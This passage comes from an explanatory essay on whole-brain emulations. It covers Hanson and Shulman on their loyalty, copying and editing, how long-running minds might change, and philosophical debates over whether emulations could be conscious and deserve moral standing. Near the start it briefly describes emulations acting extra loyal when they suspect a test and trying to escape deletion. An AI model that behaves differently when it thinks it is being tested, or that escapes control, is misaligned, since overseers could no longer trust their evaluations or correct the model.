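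Shulman also suggests observing the emulation's software directly for signs of disloyalty. That would require new neuroscience to identify disloyalty in patterns of neural activity. Staged situations don't require this, but emulations might behave differently if they suspect a test. Hanson expects them to know that operators sometimes place them in simulations they can't tell from reality, and to be especially loyal whenever something unusual happens, in case it is a test. Operators would then be measuring how an emulation behaves when it suspects a test. They could rerun the same scene with small changes, since a copy from the saved state remembers none of the earlier attempts, but if the emulation was already suspicious when its state was saved, every copy would be too.

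Shulman thinks that what he calls superorganisms would come to dominate an unregulated market. These are groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, mostly by accepting deletion. A willing member can work for an hour while fresh and then give up its computer to another fresh copy, whereas an emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape. Shulman expects competition to push wages down to the cost of running an emulation. Even a modest lead in productivity would then let superorganisms outbid everyone else for computers, and emulations that depended on wages and refused deletion could no longer afford to run. Regulation might not hold, because countries that restricted superorganisms could fall behind countries that didn't.

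Shulman doesn't think this requires a new kind of person, because some people already hold suitable beliefs. He cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys someone's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who thinks psychological similarity is what matters might see being deleted and replaced by a copy from the previous night as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. Someone who thinks deletion is death might still accept it, as a soldier accepts death for her country. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future selves would have a reason to encourage loyalty among them. If it were about to become two copies and cared about both equally, it would want each copy to care as much about the other as about itself.

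In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that shared values have always been easier to maintain in small groups than in large ones. The parts of one brain share more values than the members of a family do, and a firm shares more than a nation. He suspects that Shulman pictures values as a small file that is very easy to install everywhere. If values are mixed up with the rest of a mind, they will shift as each copy adapts to its own work, and finding and reversing the shifts could take a lot of effort. An organisation could prevent adaptation by running only brief copies of one central emulation, but it would have no easy way to merge what they learn, so it would end up with a worker who is fairly good at every task but worse at each than a specialist.

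Hanson also thinks shared values are less useful than Shulman supposes. Two copies of one woman would both want to live with her husband, which would make them rivals. Members of a superorganism need to value the group above the individual, and being similar doesn't ensure that they do. Hanson argues that property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of the same gains. For example, an emulation could agree before copying itself that each copy's life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. In his 1994 essay, Hanson also reported that identical twins who live together differ more than twins reared apart, and he expected members of a million-copy family to try even harder to be different.

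Hanson and Shulman agree about more than their exchange suggests. Hanson forecasts that most emulations would be temporary copies, and that they would regard ending after a short task as something they choose not to remember. But he does not accept that willing short-lived copies would lead to vast groups with one set of aims. His examples of families, firms and nations are weaker evidence than they look, because none of these groups has been able to return its members to an earlier state. His point about learning is harder to answer. Shulman's method keeps values fixed by discarding experience, so it suits guards, inspectors and others whose work is short and repetitive. A group whose members must spend years learning different jobs would have to let them change.

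### Editing the copies

An operator could copy one saved state twice, change a single setting in one of the copies, give both the same tasks and compare the results. Because the copies start out identical, any difference would come from the edit or from random noise, which repeated runs would average out. Drug trials in humans can't make this comparison, because they compare different people or the same person at different times. Shulman mentions edits that imitate drugs, neurosurgery and genetic differences. He expects most of them to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill and a few to make it more productive, and the operators would delete the failures. In 1994, Hanson foresaw similar experiments using the equivalent of psychoactive drugs or even torture. He didn't advocate them, and suspected that employers would find the values they wanted within ordinary human variety.

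This kind of trial and error can start without a theory of the brain, but it can't succeed without the new knowledge of the brain that it produces. Anyone could test Hanson's 1,000 tweaks one at a time, but two harmless changes may do damage together, and the tweaks make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. Some harm would also appear late. Ruling out an edit that causes depression after ten years requires running an edited copy for ten subjective years. At a speed factor of 1,000 this takes less than four days, but testing every pair for that long would take about five million years of emulated life. Most early edits would therefore probably be simple ones that turn a single drive up or down.

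Hanson and Scott Alexander disagree about how much simple edits could change emulations. Hanson thinks emulations are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely, and more likely to lose some of their inclination towards art, sex or parenting. He expects the most entrenched features to last longest, including those that support social life and those that humans share with most other mammals. Alexander, in a passage that Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, expects employers to suppress sexual desire almost immediately, add stimulants, and end up with workers who never want to think about anything except their task. He calls the result "effectively inhuman". Hanson replies that Alexander, who has a demanding job and writes a great deal in his spare time, is the kind of worker an employer would want to copy with little change.

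Researchers could make money by proving Hanson wrong. A commenter on the same post imagines researchers finding an edit that lets an emulation do the same work with 10% less computing power. If they licensed the edit for 5% of the emulation's wages, they would collect that share of a whole industry's wages until somebody found a better edit.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom worries about where such incentives would lead in the long run. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, he thinks competition could remove whatever doesn't help a mind earn a living. Happiness might survive if cheerful workers do better, but he doesn't think this is obvious. Minds might hand over more and more of their thinking to outside services, until little distinguished one individual from another. If consciousness weren't an efficient way to earn wages,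 it could disappear too, leaving an advanced civilisation with no conscious beings to enjoy it. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom also argues that life's long record of success is poor evidence about its prospects, because intelligent observers could only find themselves on a planet where evolution had gone far enough to produce them.

Competition would remove a trait only if the trait hindered an emulation more than it helped, someone found an edit that removed it without damaging anything important, and no law or agreement prevented the edit. Hanson disputes how much of a hindrance many traits are. In Overcoming Bias' *Can Human-Like Software Win?* he points out that human-like minds have the advantage of fitting existing language, firms, law and government. An emulation that no longer understood envy or affection would be a poor negotiator among emulations that still felt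 them. This protection weakens as more emulations are edited, so social traits could last a long time and then disappear quickly.

### Minds that run for centuries

An emulation could also change without anyone selecting or editing it. Hanson expects old minds to become inflexible, partly because of experience with software. Programmers who keep modifying an old program find each change harder than the last, until starting again takes less work. Lemire (2015) states as a law that any software system, "including advanced intelligences", becomes less flexible and more fragile over time. In 1994 Hanson guessed that emulations might reach their limit after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years, and that some might go mad in a way nobody has yet seen.

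Evidence from humans covers only the beginning of such a life. Fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, declines with age, though researchers disagree about when this starts. Comparisons between people of different ages often show lower scores from the thirties onwards. K. Warner Schaie's Seattle Longitudinal Study, which began in 1956 and tested the same people repeatedly, found no reliable average decline in mental abilities before 60, but a decline in all of them by 74. The records stop at about a century because few people live longer. An emulation with a speed factor of 1,000 would live through a subjective century in 37 days.

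Whether an emulation would decline in the same way depends on the cause. In a long comment thread on Overcoming Bias, one side blames ageing cells, noting that muscle and liver cells deteriorate too, although their tasks never change. The other side is not convinced that cell ageing explains everything, and suspects that a brain also becomes committed to what it has learned. It cites the old observation that scientific theories are replaced only when their supporters die. Modelled neurons don't age unless the model includes ageing. If ageing cells are the cause, an emulation scanned at 40 could indefinitely keep a 40-year-old's ability to learn. If accumulated learning is the cause, the emulation would inherit the problem along with the rules by which its synapses change. Human studies can hardly separate the two explanations, because people age as they gain experience.

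Personality is fairly stable from one decade to the next. In 2000, Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio pooled 152 long-term studies to measure how well people kept their rank relative to others over about seven years. The correlation rose from 0.31 in childhood to a plateau of about 0.74 between the ages of 50 and 70. If changes simply accumulated at the plateau rate, the correlation would fall to about 0.05 after 67 years, and nothing would be left of the original ranking after three centuries. The real decline would probably be smaller, because part of the gap between 0.74 and 1 comes from error in the tests. Genes or early development may also keep returning people to their own typical levels, in which case the correlation would stop falling well above zero.

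Studies spanning decades haven't settled which assumption is better. One compared teachers' ratings of Scottish 14-year-olds with ratings of 174 of the same people at 77, and the simple correlations showed no significant stability in any of six characteristics. But different people made the two sets of ratings, and an analysis that allowed for this found some stability in moods. After three hundred subjective years, a woman's emulation might still have her temper, or it might be no more like her than a stranger is.

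Operators who disliked how an emulation had changed could restore an earlier saved state, but they would lose whatever it had learned since. Hanson argued in 1994 that if minds do wear out, it would be profitable to train only copies saved before some critical subjective age.

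## The case that a mind does not depend on what it is made of

Hanson, Shulman and Caplan mainly forecast what emulations would do. Their forecasts assume that a computer could do what a brain does, but most would hold even if emulations felt nothing. Whether a computer could think and feel like a person, as well as act like one, depends on substrate independence, the thesis that a mind depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of.

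### Behaviour, psychology and experience

The claim that a mind does not depend on what it is made of has three versions. The weakest is that a system built from another material, such as silicon, could behave in every situation as a particular brain would. A stronger version is that the system could also have that brain's psychology, meaning its beliefs, wants, memories and ways of reasoning, as internal states that produce the behaviour. The strongest is that the system would also have conscious experience, seeing red and feeling pain just as the original does.

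A machine could match a person's behaviour without matching their psychology. If it looked up a woman's replies in an impossibly large table, like the calculator with stored answers, it would talk exactly as she does, but nothing in it would correspond to her grudge against her sister. It is much harder to settle whether a machine could match her psychology without matching her conscious experience.

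The first two versions are enough for an emulation to inherit its source's traits. The third matters most for how people should treat an emulation.

*Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) relies on the third version to argue that future civilisations might run so many simulated people that we are probably among them. Simulated people count in this argument only if they are conscious. Bostrom takes substrate independence as given, but he assumes only that a computer would have experiences if it emulated a brain by replicating the structure of its computational processes in fine enough detail, for example synapse by synapse. He doesn't claim that substrate independence is a necessary truth, or that any program that passes for human must be conscious.

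Under this thesis, transmitters and other brain chemicals can still affect experience. According to Bostrom, they do so only through their influence on the brain's computation. A model could therefore represent serotonin with a number that has the same effects on the modelled cells as serotonin has on real ones.

### Functionalism and multiple realizability

Most defences of the thesis start from functionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines this as the doctrine that something is a thought, a desire or a pain because of the role it plays in a cognitive system, whatever its internal constitution. Pain, for example, is the state that injuries usually cause and that makes people wince, unless they also want to look brave. Wanting to look brave is itself a mental state, so this account defines pain partly by its relation to other mental states. *Troubles with Functionalism* (Block,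 1978) explains that functionalism requires the right causal relations among internal states, while behaviourism requires only the right inputs and outputs. A behaviourist might therefore have to accept that the machine with the table has a mind, but a functionalist would not.

In the 1960s the American philosopher Hilary Putnam compared mental states to the states of a Turing machine. A table of instructions specifies, for each state and each symbol the machine reads, what it does and which state it enters next. A state is defined by its place in the table, so a machine made of gears can be in the same state as one made of transistors. Putnam applied this idea to pain. If pain were one particular physical and chemical state, mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be in that state to feel pain. He thought it far more likely that they share a kind of organisation, which their different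 brains implement in different ways.

Jerry Fodor extended this argument in 1974 to sciences other than psychology. Economists can state laws about money, although coins, banknotes and cheques have no interesting physical property in common. Fodor expected the laws of psychology also to group together states that physicists would never group.

The comparison between species supports emulation less than it seems to. Octopus and human brains have very different layouts, but both consist of neurons that signal with many of the same chemicals. If both animals feel pain, this shows that pain can occur in brains with different wiring, but not that it can occur in a different material. Computers that do arithmetic or play chess are better evidence that the material can change, but only for abilities. No comparable case exists for experience, because nobody can independently check whether a machine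 has any.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, tries to get around this problem with a thought experiment. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. He first defines a system's functional organisation as a set of components, the possible states of each one, and a set of rules. The rules determine the system's outputs and how each component's next state depends on the inputs and the present states of all the others. This is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's description of a brain by a state x and rules f and g, except that Chalmers also divides the state into parts.

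Two systems are functional isomorphs if they have the same organisation, described in enough detail to determine how they would behave in any situation, and are in corresponding states. Chalmers thinks a neuron-by-neuron description of a brain is probably detailed enough. Under his principle of organisational invariance, any functional isomorph of a conscious system has exactly the same experiences as that system.

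He defends the principle by supposing that it is false and looking for an absurd consequence. He imagines a silicon isomorph of himself, called Robot, that has no experience at all. Surgeons could turn him into a copy of Robot in small steps. They first replace one neuron with a chip that responds to every signal as the neuron did, using tiny devices to convert electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and back. They then replace a neighbouring neuron and remove the converters between the two chips, which can now communicate digitally. They continue until no neurons are left.

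Because every chip does what its neuron did, the patient's organisation and behaviour stay the same throughout. If he is at a basketball game, he praises the players' bright red and yellow uniforms at every stage. He also still judges that they look bright, at least if a judgment is a state with a certain causal role. But by assumption he has vivid experiences at the beginning and none at the end, so the experiences must either vanish at one step or fade over many.

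If experience vanished at a single step of the replacement, one neuron would make the difference between rich experience and none. Surgeons could then make a person's experience blink on and off by switching between the neuron and its chip. If they replaced that neuron a few molecules at a time, a few molecules might make the whole difference. Chalmers finds this very implausible because no known fundamental law contains such a jump. Small causes can have large effects in chaotic systems, but those effects still pass through intermediate values.

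If the experiences faded, the patient at the halfway point, whom Chalmers calls Joe, might see tepid pink where the original patient saw bright red, hear the roaring crowd as a distant rumble, and feel a mild twinge instead of a throbbing headache. Yet he would complain about the noise and insist that the uniforms were dazzling. He would be wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing, despite being conscious, sensible and attentive. When people fall asleep, their ability to respond and discriminate fades along with their experience, but Joe could still tell every shade of red from every other.

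Chalmers considers this implausible too. The remaining possibility is that experience stays the same at every step, so Robot must be conscious after all.

The philosopher John Searle imagined a different outcome, in which the patient realises that he is going blind but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient could not form this horrified thought. The remaining neurons are behaving exactly as they did when they supported ordinary thoughts about basketball, and Searle would be unlikely to say that the chips were having the new thought.

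If this argument works, it shows that Robot has experiences, but Robot might still see blue where Chalmers sees red. To rule this out, Chalmers divides the replacement into ten equal stages. Red and blue are too different to be linked by ten unnoticeable changes, so at least one stage must produce a noticeable difference. He then imagines surgeons building the circuit for that stage, installing it beside the neurons it could replace, and adding a switch. Each time someone flips the switch, the patient's experience of an apple's colour should change. But the patient's organisation is the same either way, so he never notices, even when he is paying full attention.

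Philosophers have had more doubts about this second argument. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima argue in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* that it uses a term in two senses. Chalmers once thought it the more powerful of the two arguments, but he now prefers the argument from fading, according to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025). The second argument also doesn't directly cover emulations that run much faster than a brain, because a circuit at that speed can't simply take over from neurons. The switch can only be tested on a version slowed to the brain's own speed. Chalmers therefore concedes that a change of speed might alter experience, though he sees no reason why it should.

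### Where the argument can fail

The chips have to do everything a neuron does that matters. Chalmers assumes that such chips are possible in principle and says that, if they aren't, his principle of organisational invariance still holds but has no implications for silicon. The principle is that if something has the same organisation, it has the same experiences. Mogensen points out that this could be true even if only living tissue ever has the organisation of a brain. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still expect every emulation to fail.

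Real emulations would also be less exact than Robot. Sandberg and Bostrom's softer criterion allows a model's errors to be as large as the brain's own noise, so its states wouldn't correspond exactly to those of the source brain. Small random errors are probably harmless, since people remain conscious despite the noise in their own brains. But the argument would not apply to a model that left out a whole process, because that model would not have the same organisation as the brain.

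The argument also assumes that a rational conscious person can't be massively wrong about his own experience. People with Anton syndrome seem to be counterexamples, because they are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that their reasoning is impaired, while Joe's works as well as anyone's. Ned Block objected in 2023 that Joe is impaired too, because the processes he uses to examine his experience give him false answers. Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because he has the same functional organisation as a healthy person. According to Mogensen, Block thinks this begs the question, since the dispute is about whether organisation is all that matters.

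Another difficulty is that Joe's reports come from the same organisation as Robot's. Anyone who believes that Robot lacks experience already thinks this organisation can produce sincere-sounding reports of colours that nobody sees, so they need a further reason to trust Joe's reports. Chalmers's reason is that Joe is conscious, and conscious people usually judge their experiences correctly. But everyone observed so far has had an ordinary brain, and it is unclear how far the pattern extends to people whose brains are half silicon.

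Mogensen offers a way to deny that Robot is conscious without accepting either fading or sudden loss. He asks readers to imagine admirers of Aristotle replacing a bronze statue of him with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point it becomes indeterminate whether the pedestal holds a bronze of Aristotle, though it never holds a bronze of anyone else. Experience might be like this if it is a pattern of brain activity, because there is no exact limit on how much silicon a brain can contain and still count as a brain. It would then be indeterminate whether Joe was having the original vivid experience, but he would definitely not be having a dimmer one or any other.

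This reply depends on two assumptions. The first is that there can be borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to make sense of. The second is that experience is holistic, meaning that the brain activity behind hearing, for example, produces experience only as part of a whole pattern. If experience were not holistic, surgeons could replace only the neurons for vision, and Joe would definitely hear the crowd but see nothing, without noticing. Mogensen defends both assumptions as plausible but controversial. If they are true, the thought experiment can't show that Robot is conscious, but they are not a reason to think that it isn't.

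An actual operation would not settle the matter either. Chalmers admits he already knows that he would report no change afterwards, and he thinks this report would be hard to dispute as evidence. But he would give the same report whether or not his experience had changed, as long as the chips preserved his organisation. The operation would therefore be a poor test of whether chips can support experience, though a good test of whether they can do the work of neurons.

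It might still change people's minds. In his later work on uploading, Chalmers imagines a time when many people have partly silicon brains and behave as they always did. He predicts that few of their friends and relatives would seriously doubt that they were conscious. His prediction about public opinion is plausible, but friends and relatives would be just as easily convinced if these people were not conscious.

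The thought experiment ends with a brain made of chips, while a scanned brain would run as a program on a computer. People often object that a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Chalmers replies that a simulated computer really is a computer, because being a computer, unlike being wet, depends only on organisation. If consciousness also depends only on organisation, a good enough simulation of a brain would be conscious. People who think consciousness also depends on living tissue, or on how the machine's physical parts act on one another, don't accept that the simulation would be conscious.

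### A mind made of people

Block's best-known objection to functionalism is that it implies too many things have minds. He imagined giving everyone in China a two-way radio and a set of simple instructions, so that together they controlled an artificial body as a brain would. China has about 1.4 billion people and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so each person would stand in for about 60 neurons. People also answer a radio far more slowly than neurons fire. If everything ran a thousand times slower than in a brain, the body would take more than three minutes to react to a tap on the shoulder. But in principle the population could have the functional organisation of somebody with a headache. Functionalism implies that there would then be a headache that belonged to none of the people taking part, which Block found absurd.

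Chalmers replies that it seems just as strange for a hundred billion neurons to have a headache, yet they do. Nobody could have predicted this by inspecting the cells, so seeming absurd is poor evidence that a system can't be conscious. He also applies the replacement argument: surgeons could swap each neuron for a tiny person who does the same job, and the same question would arise about the patient halfway through. The tiny people could then take over one another's tasks, keeping written notes about each component, until one of them did all the work. Chalmers accepts that the resulting system would have experiences, though the worker inside would not share them.

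The reply weakens Block's objection, but the brain and the population still differ in one respect. Each of us knows from our own case that a brain can have experiences, and nobody has comparable evidence about a population. Those who already accept functionalism will accept Chalmers's conclusion about the notes on paper, and others will take that conclusion as a reason to reject one of his premises. The objection has little force against the weaker versions of the thesis, because if everyone followed the instructions, the body would behave like a person, only more slowly, and would have internal states that played the roles of beliefs and wants.

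### Pausing, copying and moving a mind

An operator can pause, copy or move any program, conscious or not. If the strongest version of substrate independence is true, an operator could do the same to a mind. An emulation could stop for a year and resume from its last state, noticing only that the date had changed. It could also continue on another machine, or on two at once.

Substrate independence doesn't guarantee that a scanned person would survive in any of these machines. Chalmers imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin who has the same organisation and the same kinds of experience as he does. If someone killed Chalmers, the twin's survival would not save him, so being a particular person depends on more than organisation. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber argues that it is rational to believe that we could survive the gradual replacement of our brains, but not being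 scanned and later run as a copy on a computer.

Death would also be a matter of degree for emulations. Sandberg said in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that an emulation restored from a backup would have died only partially, which seems less bad than the permanent end of experience and identity.

### The moral standing of an emulation

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that two beings can deserve different moral consideration only if they differ in some relevant way, and that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant. What a being is made of is not such a property, so an emulation with the same mental life as its source would deserve the same consideration.

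Moral theories differ on how much of substrate independence must be true for an emulation to have moral standing. If the capacity for pleasure and pain is what matters, as utilitarians hold, an emulation has standing only if it is conscious. If rational capacities matter, as followers of Kant hold, an emulation might have standing because it shares its source's psychology.

Equal standing would not entitle an emulation to everything that belonged to its source. Chalmers finds it natural to say that if the original person survives the scan, the emulation has some rights but no claim to her possessions or friends. The emulation would also be much easier to harm. *Sims and Vulnerability* quotes Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the computer could erase or alter an emulation's mental states, or illegally copy it without being noticed. The paper compares the emulation's position to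 a small child's, except that an emulation of an adult might stay that vulnerable for its whole existence.

Nobody can yet confirm or rule out that an emulation would be conscious, and researchers will probably emulate animals long before people. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) therefore proposes a principle of analogy, under which researchers should act as though an emulation may have any mental property that its original has, and treat it as they would treat the original. A researcher can follow this principle while doubting that software feels anything. According to BioEdge, it implies that mistreating a virtual laboratory animal would be just as wrong as mistreating a real one.

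A scientist who wanted to cause pain in an emulated mouse would then need as strong a justification as for a live one. This removes one attraction of animal emulations, that they might spare live animals. Editing the emulations could restore some of this benefit. In an earlier account of his views in Gizmodo, Sandberg suggested giving virtual mice virtual painkillers.

The principle requires caution about each emulation but doesn't cover how to weigh large numbers of them. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is only a 1% chance that its mouse emulation can suffer. If it runs a painful experiment on a million copies, the expected harm equals that of the same experiment on 10,000 live mice, so using 100 live mice instead would do less expected harm.

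It is also a poor guide to early, faulty emulations, because a badly adjusted model of a healthy mouse might be in constant pain that the mouse never felt. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a ban on research into artificial consciousness, partly because engineers could cause suffering by mistake and fail to recognise it. To treat a faulty emulation well, researchers would have to look for signs of distress in the emulation itself, but the same faults might prevent it from showing any.

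## The case that a mind depends on living tissue or on the right hardware

Someone who doubts that a computer could have a person's mind can disagree with Chalmers in two ways. They can say that a computer might have exactly the organisation of a brain and still feel nothing. Or they can accept his view that the same organisation brings the same experience, but argue that a computer could never have that organisation because only living cells can do everything neurons do.

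In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar describes two positions among philosophers who appeal to biology. Ned Block thinks biology contributes something to consciousness beyond any function it performs. If he is right, an emulation could have its source's patience, plans and jokes but no experience. Rosa Cao thinks biology matters because it performs functions that nothing else can. On that view, the emulation might also lack the patience, because whatever the model left out could be part of what made the source patient.

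John Searle's argument about computer programs, integrated information theory and most arguments based on life cast doubt only on whether an emulation would have an inner life. Arguments based on energy and on the fine detail of neurons also cast doubt on whether it would copy the person's character.

### Running a program

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook, written in English, for handling Chinese characters that he can't read. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the characters by shape, follows the rules and passes out answers that native speakers find sensible. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that no program is enough by itself to produce understanding.

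Searle also considered a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is close to whole-brain emulation. In this version, the man operates a huge system of water pipes, with a valve for each synapse, and the answer comes out at the far end. The man still understands no Chinese, and Searle thinks it absurd to say that the man and the pipes understand it together. He argues that the pipes reproduce the brain's pattern of firing but not its power to produce thoughts, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet.

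Functionalists usually reply that the man is only a component, like a single neuron, and that the whole system does the understanding. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. But nobody can picture such a system well enough to trust their sense that nothing in it understands. If the brain has 100 trillion synapses and each carries one signal a second, a man handling one signal a second would need about three million years to produce one second of brain activity.

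Chalmers answers Searle's storm comparison by saying that a simulated computer really is a computer, but this helps only if thinking is more like arithmetic than like wetness. In the LessWrong discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, one commenter gives the same answer using a calculator as the example. The person replying agrees, but admits they have never seen a compelling argument that consciousness is computational in this way. Neither comparison settles whether functionalism is true.

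Searle argued mainly about intentionality, the property of being about something. In his view, an emulation's grudge against its source's sister would not really be about her or anything else, though the grudge would still make the emulation refuse her calls. He therefore denies that the emulation has beliefs and wants in the full sense, but his argument allows that it could act as its source would.

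Searle allows that any machine with causal powers equal to the brain's could think, but he doesn't specify which powers count, so an engineer couldn't use his argument to tell whether a particular machine thinks.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory, which specifies the physical properties a system needs to be conscious. He starts from features that every experience supposedly has, such as being unified, and derives a physical requirement from each. Under this theory, a conscious system must affect itself as a whole in a way that its parts, taken separately, do not.

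To measure this, a theorist considers every way of cutting the system's internal connections to divide it into parts. For each cut, she calculates how much less the system's present state would determine about its previous and next states. The smallest loss is the system's integrated information, written φ. If some cut causes no loss, φ is zero, and the system as a whole is not conscious. Where candidate systems overlap, only the one with the highest φ counts as conscious.

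Two switches, A and B, can illustrate the calculation. At each step, each switch takes the other's previous value:

A(t+1) = B(t)

B(t+1) = A(t)

Cutting the link in either direction loses information, so φ is above zero. Another pair, X and Y, can represent the same states differently. X is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they match, while Y is simply the value of A. The rules for the new pair are:

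X(t+1) = X(t)

Y(t+1) = 1 if X(t) and Y(t) differ, otherwise 0

Each state of the first pair has exactly one counterpart in the second, and both pairs go through corresponding states for as long as they run. But in the second pair Y never affects X, so cutting the link from Y to X changes nothing, and φ is zero.

Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation requires the model's rule to match the brain's only after a one-to-one relabelling of states. X and Y emulate A and B by that definition, but integrated information theory gives the two pairs different values of φ. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) gives another example, with three systems of three units each. All three behave alike and go through equivalent sequences of states, but the theory divides one of them into two because its signals travel in only one direction.

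Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, apply the theory to a basic stored-program computer that exactly simulates a small system called PQRS. PQRS has four logic gates and the computer has 117, according to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), which discusses the same example. Four gates have 16 possible states, so a list of the state that follows each one describes everything PQRS can do, and the computer reproduces all of it. PQRS is a single irreducible system, but the computer as a whole has φ = 0. Some small groups of its gates do have φ above zero, but their causal structure is unrelated to that of PQRS and would be the same if the computer were simulating a different system.

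Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could simulate a person's behaviour, possibly by simulating her neurons, without reproducing her experience. This is an extrapolation, because nobody can calculate φ for a real processor or a brain. The number of ways to divide a system into two groups grows too quickly, from seven for four gates to about 8 × 10³⁴ for 117. Proving that φ is zero is easier, since it takes only one division that makes no difference to the system.

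In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch say they suspect that a conventional computer would split into many tiny systems, because each of its gates connects to few others. They compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which doesn't bend the space around the computer running it. The published version, Tononi and Koch (2015), goes further and concludes that computers running faithful simulations of the human brain "would experience next to nothing".

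Integrated information theory does not require living tissue. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as people if its causal structure were close enough to a natural brain's. Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, reports that Tononi and Koch accept this for neuromorphic devices, whose circuits imitate neurons, if their connections and dynamics resemble the brain's. Some chips sold as neuromorphic might not qualify. Each core of Intel's Loihi, for example, updates up to 1,024 model neurons in turn on shared digital circuits, so the model neurons don't act on one another directly as real ones do.

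An operator could therefore move an emulation from a conventional data centre to suitable neuromorphic hardware, and it would become conscious without being able to report any change. Chalmers's replacement argument conflicts with the theory at a similar point. Tononi could accept a brain as conscious if every neuron had its own chip, but not if a single processor had taken over the work of all the chips.

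Critics object that this makes the theory untestable. A feed-forward network, in which signals never loop back, always has φ = 0. But *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes that such a network can reproduce the input-output behaviour of any system with feedback. The two systems would then give the same reports, so comparing those reports could not show that feedback is necessary for consciousness. Defenders reply in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) that a theory of consciousness has to account for a very wide range of evidence without adding arbitrary ingredients. That standard is reasonable, but most of the evidence comes from living human brains, which have both the organisation and the causal structure, so it is little help in judging a machine that has only one of them.

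The theory also attributes consciousness to some unlikely things. Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, objects that under the theory, a large enough circuit for correcting errors in data would be far more conscious than a person, even if the circuit were simple. Tononi accepted that a large enough grid of simple units would be conscious. Functionalists who accept that the population of China could have a headache can't easily call this absurd. Still, Tononi's conclusions about the grid and the emulation depend on the same postulates, so anyone who rejects his conclusion about the grid needs another reason to accept the one about the emulation.

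### Life and metabolism

Biological naturalists think consciousness needs something that living things have and present computers lack. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes this case in detail in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). In his account, the brain's most basic job is to keep the body alive. It constantly predicts the state of the heart, blood and gut and corrects any dangerous change, and emotions are what this regulation feels like. Every neuron also has to keep rebuilding itself from the food it receives, whereas a processor keeps its structure whether its program succeeds or fails.

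Seth's argument is mainly about artificial intelligence. He thinks conscious machines are unlikely on current trajectories but become more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. An emulation would be very like a brain, at least in its organisation. In Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, Seth's response to this idea is that some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of the brain would have to include metabolism too.

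Modellers could add metabolism to an emulation. Level 6 of the roadmap's scale already includes the concentrations of small molecules. If metabolism matters because it affects how neurons signal, a detailed enough model would reproduce that effect. But a simulated metabolism does not break down sugar or keep any cell alive, just as Searle's simulated rainstorm does not get anyone wet. If consciousness requires a system that is actually keeping itself alive, adding detail to the simulation would not produce it.

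In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith says he thinks life is relevant to explaining the mind, because a cell that maintains its own boundary and responds to its surroundings already has some of what a subject needs. He grants that life came to seem unlikely to explain the mind once biologists had made it less mysterious by explaining what living things do. In later work he also stresses the rhythms and electrical fields that spread through living brains, which a computer can represent but doesn't itself have.

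Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's general position but thinks his reliance on prediction is probably a mistake. Prediction is the central step in Seth's argument because it connects feeling with staying alive. If Godfrey-Smith is right, biological naturalists need a different explanation of why metabolism should matter to experience.

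Other commentators doubt that the relevant properties belong only to living things. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might also occur elsewhere. *Diverse Intelligence* points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and to surprising abilities in very simple systems, and considers it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) comes closer to Seth. It rejects computational functionalism and argues that integrated information theory assumes a physical system that can sustain itself against decay. If engineers could build such a system without cells, a mind would require the right hardware rather than living tissue.

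Block bases part of his argument on an experiment that Mandelbaum (2022) explains in *Everything and More*. In a method that George Sperling introduced in 1960, people briefly see three rows of four letters. After the letters vanish, a cue tells them which row to report, and they can name three or four letters from whichever row is cued. Without a cue, they can name only three or four of the twelve. Block infers that people consciously see all the letters but have access to only a few, so consciousness can't simply be availability for report, reasoning and action. He prefers a biological theory, in which consciousness depends on the specific machinery that converts electrical signals to chemical ones and back.

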